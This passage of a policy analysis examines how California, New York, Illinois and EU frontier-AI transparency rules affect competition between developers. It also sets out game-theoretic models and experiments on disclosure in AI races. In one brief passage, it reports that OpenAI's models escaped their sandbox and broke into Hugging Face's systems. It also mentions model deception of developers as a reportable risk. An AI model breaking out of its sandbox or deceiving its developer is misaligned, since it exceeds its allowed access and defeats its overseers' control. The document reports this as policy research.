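Current laws mostly require frontier developers to publish how they manage risk. California's law, which New York and Illinois largely copied, does not require them to publish how much computing power they used, what they plan to train next or what their large customers pay. Developers either report the information that would most help a rival to a regulator in confidence or do not disclose it at all.

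### The rules side by side

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists competition among the things greater transparency can advance. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most parts of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws are about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crime by the model without human supervision, or loss of control over the model.

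The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and dates the accord to 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Rivals will learn from these audits only if someone publishes the findings.

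| Item and rule | Who sees it | When | Detail | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: California, New York, Illinois | Public | Updated yearly | Procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | In California and New York, for trade secrets and security |
| Safety framework: EU code | EU AI Office; public if needed to manage risk | Within five working days of approval | Full for the office, summary for the public | Public version only |
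| Evaluation results: California, New York, Illinois | Public | By the model's release | Summary of risk assessments | As for frameworks |
| Evaluation results: EU code | EU AI Office; public if needed to manage risk | By the model's release | Full for the office, summary for the public | Public version only |
| Incident report: California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Short, plain description | Confidential, apart from yearly totals |
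| Incident report: New York | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Description of the incident | Goes to the regulator, not the public |
| Incident report: Illinois | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Description of the incident | Goes to regulators, not the public |
| Incident report: EU code | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Causes, harm and response | Confidential |
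| Internal-use risk summary: California, Illinois | State emergency agency | Every three months in California, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Summary | Confidential in California |
| Training compute: California | Nobody | – | – | – |
| Training compute: EU | EU AI Office | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; the figure on request | Total operations and training time | Confidential |
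| Audit findings: Illinois | Auditor, then others under the law's publication rules | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law | Set by the publication rules |
| Audit findings: White House accord | Auditor and company | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Depends on the coming standards | Voluntary |

New York also makes large developers file a statement of who they are and who owns them. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, but competitors will learn little from it.

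### What rivals can read

A California framework covers ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects its weights from theft. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Rivals will learn little that is new, because the major developers were already publishing such frameworks, according to SB 53.

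SB 53 gives rivals a reason to believe one another's frameworks. A large developer must comply with its own framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a developer writes that it will not release a model that passes a certain biology test until a particular safeguard works. Before SB 53, a rival might have dismissed this as public relations. Now the developer would break the law by ignoring the promise, and would have to announce it if it weakened the promise. Rivals that want to settle on similar limits, for safety or for profit, can therefore rely on one another's frameworks a little more. Their reliance is still limited, because each developer writes its own framework and may keep its promises vague or make them depend on what others do.

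The penalties are also small. California fines a large developer at most $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the fine. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. A developer with a valuable secret might well risk the fine rather than disclose it.

When a developer releases a frontier model in California, it must publish a transparency report that gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Customers would find out most of this anyway. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A rival could learn something from these summaries about the model's abilities in biology or hacking, but only as the model goes on sale, when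 the rival can start testing it directly. Developers do not have to publish reports on models they use only internally.

Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York has the same rule (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026). A redaction can itself reveal information. Students in Jansen and Pollak's experiment correctly guessed what a silent rival was probably hiding, and a developer that redacts its biology results for the first time may prompt a similar guess.

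Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules for publishing the results. If rivals can read the results, they will learn whether a developer keeps to its framework, which makes the framework's promises even more believable. But annual audits, like annual reports, would probably come too late to police a pause.

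### What stops at the regulator

An early version of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments for models they use internally. According to the same legislative analysis, lawmakers dropped this requirement and instead had developers send summaries in confidence to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a similar duty to send summaries to that state's emergency agency.

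This change matters for competition because an internal model is often the developer's next product. If a summary reported a new risk of expert-level help with cyberattacks, a rival would learn that a model much better at hacking existed, perhaps months before its release, and might speed up its own work. During a pause, the same summary might reveal that a developer was violating it.

Incident reports also go to regulators first. In New York, they go to the state's financial regulator, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. In California, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports on to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

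From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The attorney general will produce a similar report on warnings from employees.

Aggregation protects firms less when there are few of them. If only two developers report incidents in a year, each can subtract its own from the total and see how many the other had. If there is only one incident, the total is that incident, and newspapers may already have named the company. As in Alberta's electricity market, leaving out the names may hide little. But a developer can learn little about a rival's prices or next training run from the number of incidents the rival had last year. Publishing figures on computing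 power in the same format would be much riskier.

There may also be very few incident reports to aggregate. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it reaches the catastrophic scale described above, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools.

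### Whom the thresholds spare

Under SB 53, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained one or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same compute threshold, and Illinois uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

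A smaller frontier developer in California has to publish basic facts about each release, report incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a framework, risk assessments or internal-use summaries, and the law's civil penalties don't apply to it. The duty to report is therefore unlikely to be a barrier to entry, especially since, according to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a plan for independent audits.

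Under the revenue test, however, a start-up that raised billions of dollars and spent it on training, but had almost no sales, could read the leaders' frameworks and risk assessments without publishing its own. That would favour a newcomer trying to catch up, which is good for competition but may be bad for safety, since such a company could be as close to the frontier as any other developer.

The compute test was meant to pick out the few most capable models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. The EU sets a lower threshold, presuming systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations regardless of revenue. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Both forecasts depend on developers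 continuing to use more computing power for each model.

### Strong models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took considerably less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more computing power (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

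McCandlish's statement fits an earlier report by Willison (2025) that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ model, although it expected later models to be much bigger. A LessWrong commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that McCandlish's word "most" is also consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

Whether a model counts as a frontier model under SB 53 depends on the total computation used in its original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total, 9 × 10²⁵, is below the threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve the same model, the total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the improved version is a frontier model, even if it has a new name.

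backslashN reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so most of this year's Claude models are probably not frontier models under SB 53. If the figure covered pre-training alone, many of Anthropic's models might still be above the threshold. New York's definition also starts from the original run, and both it and the Illinois law closely follow California's, so the result should be much the same in both states.

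Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, leaves a large gap in how these laws count computing power. If the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one took 5 × 10²⁵, the small one may fall below the threshold even though it owes much of its ability to the large one. SB 53 doesn't mention the computing power used to train the large model or generate its outputs. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that regulators often leave out distillation and synthetic data (training examples generated by a model). The EU does count the computing power used to generate synthetic data, and its lower threshold would catch the small model in this example anyway.

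If even one of Anthropic's models is above the threshold, the company is still a large frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a framework and file internal-use summaries. But those duties, like the duty to report incidents, concern its frontier models. For any Claude model below the threshold, California encourages but does not require incident reports.

McCandlish argued that the compute threshold was also why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the rules. That may be true, but lowering the threshold to cover every model involved might not have been enough, because SB 53's narrow definition of an incident could still have excluded the breach.

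Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If so, the proposal is less suspicious than one that would burden only competitors, and limiting it to large developers would spare small ones. The threshold would also bring more releases under public reporting without revealing how much computing power any of them used.

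Even the lower threshold may not remain useful. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. Computing power would still be very important, but much of it would go into experiments and synthetic data rather than the final run. The number of operations in the final run would then become a steadily worse indicator of which developers are ahead.

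McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure had a competitive downside, and the LessWrong commenter's response suggests how it might arise. The commenter had estimated that an earlier family of Claude models took about as much training as 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips could provide. After the announcement, the commenter lowered that estimate to about 25,000 chips and cut the guess at the models' size by nearly a third. These are an outsider's guesses, but a rival with its own training data could probably learn more. An exact figure for each model would be far more informative than this upper limit on "most" models.

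The figure also complicates any pause that relies on detecting large training runs. backslashN called it "really bad news" for such agreements because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough to train dangerous models. The commenter replied that matching Anthropic's strongest models may still take 10²⁶ operations or more, even with this year's better methods. If so, monitors could still catch attempts to reach the frontier, though not for as long as they had hoped.

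### Whether useful transparency gives away secrets

Bommasani and colleagues argued in the California expert report that most useful transparency reveals few trade secrets. The contents of SB 53 largely support this. An outsider can judge a company's precautions from its account of who tested a model, what risks they looked for and what the company did about them, but a competitor cannot learn from that account how to build the model. The leading developers also published frameworks before they had to, which they would be unlikely to have done if the documents revealed much of use to competitors.

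But which information is useful depends on the question. To know whether a developer is slowing down, outsiders would need to see its training compute, the abilities of its unreleased models and its spending on safety research. Rivals want the same information, and because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, the published documents would contain little of it, however much the public needed it. The expert report's argument therefore works well for disclosures about how developers manage risk, but much less well for disclosures about how fast they are moving.

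### Which items could change competition

The electricity result carries over only if there are few firms, output affects the price, and rivals learn something new. The first condition holds about equally for every item, because the thresholds cover only a small group of close competitors, but the other two vary from item to item.

| Item | Could it affect prices or output? | Would rivals learn much from it? |
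|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, if it says when training or release would stop | Little, since most leaders already publish one |
| Evaluation results | Yes, mainly by prompting rivals to speed up | Little, since they appear with the model |
| Incident reports | Rarely | Perhaps, but regulators keep them confidential |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Yes, since they hint at the next model | A great deal, if they could read them |
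| Training compute | Yes, since it shows scale and efficiency | A great deal, but only the EU collects it |
| Audit findings | Indirectly, by making frameworks more credible | Somewhat, but only once a year |

Most of the items made public fail the last test, and the informative ones mostly go only to a regulator. None of the laws requires developers to publish their prices or the capacity available to customers, which is the information that would most help them keep prices high. So the current rules seem unlikely to produce the result seen in electricity. A framework with firm promises, backed by a published audit, comes closest to giving rivals a way to hold back together, and safety is at least as plausible a reason for them to do so as profit.

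That could change as the rules expand. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policies, and California is already considering some. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended independent testing at every stage of training, as well as transparency about how much companies use AI to develop new AI. Both would produce information about models that are months from release. Rivals would learn little from confidential reports, but if California published the results, developers would for the first time have to show one another what they were building.

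## Models and experiments on disclosure in an AI race

If developers published what their unreleased models could do, each would learn how close its rivals were, which might change how much care it took. Several researchers have modelled such races. In these studies, the effect of disclosure on safety depends largely on what rivals learn: how capable a developer is, whether it has slowed down, or what danger it has found.

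### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures the enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

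Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its rival could win by choosing anything below 0.5, and would do so because losing is worth nothing. The leader would then cut its own safety, and the rival would cut further. They would stop only when the leader's safety fell to 0.3, because then the rival couldn't win even by taking no precautions. At that level, the winning AI would cause a disaster 70% of the time.

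A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether the race is close. In this example, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. A stronger team chooses more safety because it is more likely to win anyway, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can be just as reckless if they are evenly matched.

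The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with an enmity of 1. A higher μ means ability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| μ | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Developers already know much about their own models, so a disclosure rule would move them from the third column to the fourth. That raises the risk or leaves it unchanged in the cases shown, but it can lower the risk when teams are less hostile. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. A rival that benefits from the leader's success stops trying to catch up sooner, so the leader can keep a safety level of twice its lead.

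### Races that depend partly on luck

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states in a similar race but allowed for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

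where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if *m* is 6, and over 99% of the time if *m* is 50. In their main example, with high enmity, public information about capabilities was riskier than private information when *m* was above 6, and safer when it was below.

The reversal occurs because evenly matched rivals change their behaviour quickly as luck becomes more important. If both know they are level, giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points when *m* is 20, but by only 1 point when *m* is 4, so they have much less reason to cut corners. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because they don't know whether the race is close enough for a small gain to matter. Public information also keeps its main benefit, which is that states compete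 less when they discover they are far apart.

It is unclear whether the frontier AI race is decisive enough to make publishing capabilities dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and developers can predict what their efforts will achieve. Researchers make forecasts from pretraining loss, which suggests that decisiveness is high in frontier AI. But several frontier developers have sold competing models for years, so a small lead has not so far been enough to win outright. If the race became more decisive over time, publishing capabilities could be safe at first and dangerous later.

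Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War examples. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and the US launched its own satellite four months later. The Soviet Union also boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. By 1961, the US had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as a case of private information, but the Soviet claims were also false, so the example supports accurate reporting at least as well as it supports openness. The examples were chosen to show how the model works and don't test it.

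### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In both models, each competitor chooses its safety level once, so nobody can slow down in response to a rival. In two papers from 2026, firms can watch each other over time, which gives disclosure a benefit that is missing from the earlier models.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until each stops for good. Going further raises a firm's profits, but also the risk of a disaster that ends the profits of both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development never goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If each firm learns only after a very long delay that the other has stopped, stopping alone achieves little, and both firms may keep going until a disaster happens.

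Somewhat faster news can also make matters worse. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. When news is slow, a firm that waits to see whether its rival has stopped takes a large risk, so it may prefer to stop first. Faster news makes waiting less risky. At intermediate levels of trust, this can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, and that outcome returns only when news becomes faster still.

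*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the most capable AI model is ahead of safety research. The firms can race or pace, where pacing means advancing together at the same rate as safety research. In one version of the model, rivals see a firm's new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, as in the inequality for a safety pause.

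The formulas give the longest lag at which pacing would survive. Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 22%. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. For simplicity, the yearly disaster rate does not depend on how far the leading model is ahead of safety research.

| Yearly disaster rate while ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
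|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None, so pacing always fails |
| 0.13 | Under 3 months |
| 0.15 | About 14 months |
| 0.20 | About 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Faster disclosure of internal models therefore matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If firms see little danger, each prefers to race even when it is being watched, and if they see enough danger, they can hold back without watching each other. This intermediate range is narrow in this example, but small changes in risk within it greatly change how fast the information must arrive. A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because racing is also an equilibrium at any lag. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

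A disclosure rule would let the rival learn of a hidden capability sooner, while a shorter lag would also bring forward the cheating firm's profit, because in the model a hidden capability earns nothing until the firm deploys it. A rule should therefore help pacing even more than a shorter lag, since the rival could respond before the hidden lead had earned anything. California's confidential summaries about internal models don't provide this benefit, because rivals never see them.

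### Warnings that reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has proof its technology is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. Anthropic faced such a decision with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. A warning lets defenders act, for instance by repairing the software. In Ding's model, a warning doesn't directly reveal the developer's progress, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival that reads the warning may conclude that it is behind.

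In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the developer is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up costs 3. It costs another 3 if the danger is confirmed, because rushing then makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt the rival too. After a warning, the rival therefore gains 4 by speeding up if the developer is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't. It breaks even when it thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer is advanced. In general, this pursuit threshold is

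*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*_L) / (*v*_H − *v*_L),

where *v*_H and *v*_L are the gains from speeding up against an advanced developer and a less advanced one, *c* is the ordinary cost, and *h* is the extra cost once the danger is confirmed.

The developer gains *b* from warning, which combines its own benefit from a lower accident risk with any outside reward. Preparing the warning lowers its payoff by *k*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3 because it has a valuable lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses 1. Advanced developers therefore stay silent more often than less advanced ones with the same proof of danger.

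Which developers stay silent affects what the rival should infer from a warning. Of the developers with proof of danger, 70% are advanced, so if all of them issued warnings, the rival would speed up after each one. Suppose instead that the return from warning is 4 and the rival always speeds up. Advanced developers then warn only if the cost is less than 1, while the others warn if it is less than 3. Only about 44% of warnings come from advanced developers, so speeding up is no longer worthwhile for the rival. If the rival never speeds up, both kinds of developer warn at any cost below 4. Advanced developers then send 70% of warnings, which makes speeding up worthwhile again.

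The rival therefore settles on speeding up after 60.61% of warnings. About 18% of advanced developers with proof of danger then issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its plans.

Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but the chance rises by 4 points if the rival speeds up in response. At a return of 4, the average warning slightly reduces the risk on net. Only about 4% of projects produce a warning, so the overall accident risk falls by 0.0244 points. If a larger outside reward raises the return to 7, more developers issue warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one, and the overall risk rises by 0.0767 points.

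A smaller reward reduces risk more, with the largest drop, 0.0394 points, at a return of about 2.5. With no reward, the return is 0.75 and risk falls by 0.0202 points. Ding proves that unrewarded warnings always reduce risk in this model. A developer whose only benefit from warning is a lower chance of an accident wouldn't accept the cost and the pursuit unless the warning made an accident less likely. This guarantee fails if developers warn for publicity, or if pursuit mainly endangers people whose losses the developer doesn't bear.

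### A confidential alternative

Ding then adds the option of reporting to defenders in confidence rather than publicly. In the example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers accident risk by 2 points rather than 3, and its return is 3.75 rather than 4. An advanced developer therefore gains only 0.25 by going public instead of reporting in confidence, and loses 3 if the rival speeds up. It will go public only if the chance that the rival speeds up is no more than 0.25/3, or 8.33%.

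Pursuit settles at exactly that rate. At any higher rate, all advanced developers would report in confidence, and public warnings would come only from developers not worth pursuing, so the rival would have no reason to speed up. With less pursuit, more developers report, either publicly or in confidence, and accident risk falls by 0.1593 points instead of 0.0244.

A regulator might easily miss this improvement. With or without the confidential channel, 60% of public warnings come from advanced developers, so the warnings would look much the same, but rivals would respond to them differently. Ding suggests comparing the dates of rivals' actions with their earlier plans for computing power and releases. A regulator would probably have to obtain those plans in confidence.

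### What compulsory publication would change

A rule requiring developers to publish every dangerous finding would end this selective silence, so the rival could no longer discount a warning on the grounds that advanced developers tend to keep quiet. In Ding's example, 70% of warnings would then come from advanced developers. That is above the 60% threshold, so the rival would speed up after every warning.

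The table's last two rows show accident risk under compulsory reporting, calculated with Ding's formula. The calculation assumes that 20% of projects produce proof of danger, as in the example, and that a compulsory confidential report has the same narrower reach as a voluntary one.

| Reporting rule | Dangerous findings reported | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
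|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary and public, return of 4 | 21% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| Voluntary and public, return of 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.0767 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 32% | 8.33% | −0.1593 |
| Compulsory and public | 100% | 100% | +0.2000 |
| Compulsory and confidential | 100% | No public warnings | −0.4000 |

Compulsory publication is the worst of the five rules in the table, but this ranking depends on numbers that Ding chose for illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for frontier AI. If only half of the dangerous findings came from advanced developers, the rival would not speed up, and compulsory publication would cut the risk by 0.6 points, more than any rule does in the table. If each warning let defenders lower the accident risk by 5 points rather than 3, the overall risk would fall by 0.2 points even if pursuit were certain.

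The advantage of confidentiality depends less on the numbers. If a confidential report reaches the same defenders as a public one and doesn't leak, it provides the full benefit of a warning without provoking pursuit. But a report that stays in a regulator's files wouldn't make anyone safer, because the defenders would never receive it.

Two of Ding's assumptions may make public warnings look more dangerous than they are. The first is that the rival can always catch up, but news that a developer had an unbeatable lead would discourage pursuit. The second is that the rival learns about progress only through these warnings. In practice, it might already know from rumours, benchmark results and new products that it was behind, and a warning would then change little. Separately, developers might run fewer tests if they had to report the results, which could make compulsory reporting less useful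 regardless of who receives the reports.

### The number of rivals and the timing of release

Most of these models have two competitors with fixed technology, which leaves out how the structure of the industry affects the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed and makes AGI, once built, more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off on average.

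This result complicates competition policy. In the electricity simulation, more competitors meant less harm from market power, but in this model a merger could make everyone safer. Having more developers could therefore make disclosure less useful for keeping prices high while making the race more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some circumstances. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Disclosure could help make such a promise convincing by giving rivals some way to check it. This effect is the reverse of Ding's, because rivals learn that a developer is moving more slowly rather than that it is ahead. Ding describes *The simple game theory of AI race* (Biais, Landier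 and Vives, 2026) as one of several models in which gaps in what rivals can observe affect both risk-taking and restraint.

Firms can also release their products too late. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that either deploy an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. A firm that deploys first wins a larger market share, but its product may turn out to be unsafe. Because the firms use similar technology, each learns something about its own product from what happens to its rival's.

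If private testing is accurate, firms learn little from early deployment but may still rush to market to avoid losing customers. If testing is poor and their products are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk of deploying first, so fewer firms may deploy early than would maximise their joint profit. Requiring developers to share test results could reduce the need to learn from real accidents. It might also give a firm less reason to pay for its own testing if it could rely on its rival's results, though Choi and colleagues don't model that choice.

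Choi and colleagues do count the benefits to consumers, and they find that a single firm would choose the right time to deploy if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefits it keeps. Suppose a product brings $1 of profit for every $4 of benefit to consumers. The firm keeps a fifth of the total benefit, so it should be liable for a fifth of any harm. It would deploy too readily if it paid less and be too cautious if it paid more.

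Competition between two firms can cause them to deploy too early even when liability is set correctly. A joint decision to delay for safety could then raise both social welfare and the firms' profits. This would justify agreements about when to deploy, but not agreements to charge more once the products were on sale.

### Races played by people and by language models

Experiments can show whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100 but might lose everything. The chance of losing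 everything was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at the higher maximum risk and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices.

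The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If two players always choose Safe in a race of nine rounds, the average length, they tie and each earns 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of losing everything is then only 10%, so the player's average earnings rise to about 99. Because the smallest lead wins the whole prize, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a single Unsafe choice is very tempting at any of the three risk levels.

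The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 80–90% higher in the fullest versions of the analysis. The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

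These results suggest that people take more risks when they see a rival taking risks, and more care when they see a rival taking care. Publishing developers' safety practices might therefore spread either good or bad practices, depending on which are more common when publication begins. But all the players could see their rivals' past choices and positions, so isolating the effect of disclosure would require an experiment that hid this information from some pairs. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when their own haste endangers others.

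In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Some of the models chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded quite differently to their rivals' choices and to being ahead or behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models.

Pham and colleagues also tested the models' understanding of the game. A model could recall the rules well and still make mistakes about the state of the race or its expected earnings. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing the required answer format, could change their later choices under the same rules. If a language model played more safely after seeing a rival's figures, the figures might only have made the task easier or harder, as may have happened with the simple pricing programs. For now, races between language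 models are better evidence about those models than about the companies that build them.

### The missing buyers

Most of these models leave out the people who would use the technology. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's success, a rival's success and a disaster. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, payoffs are the firms' own profits. If two firms agreed to delay a safe product for a year just to keep earning money from the old one, none of these models would count the loss to customers. They can show when disclosure would help firms slow down, but not whether the slowdown would be worth that loss.

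Firms that coordinate for profit would not necessarily choose the safest pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, two firms can both earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safe limit than by pacing together. Each accepts some risk of disaster in return for higher profits during its own turn. Data that let the firms check whose turn it is could then help sustain this arrangement, which benefits both firms but puts everyone else in more danger.

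Ding's results have a similar gap. As Ding notes, a full comparison would have to include the value of faster innovation. The confidential channel improves safety partly because the rival speeds up less often, so buyers would wait longer for the rival's next model. In the example, adding the channel lowers accident risk by a further 0.135 percentage points. If an accident would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth about $1.35 billion per project. The channel would be worthwhile only if the cost of the delay to buyers and firms, plus the cost of reporting, were less than that.

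## What happened when AI developers published capability data

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each let rivals see figures that developers normally keep private. The order of events can rule out some explanations of what followed but can rarely prove one, because the evidence covers only two companies and a few weeks.

### OpenAI's chart and its proposal for common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The company tested the models on internal code it had kept out of their training.

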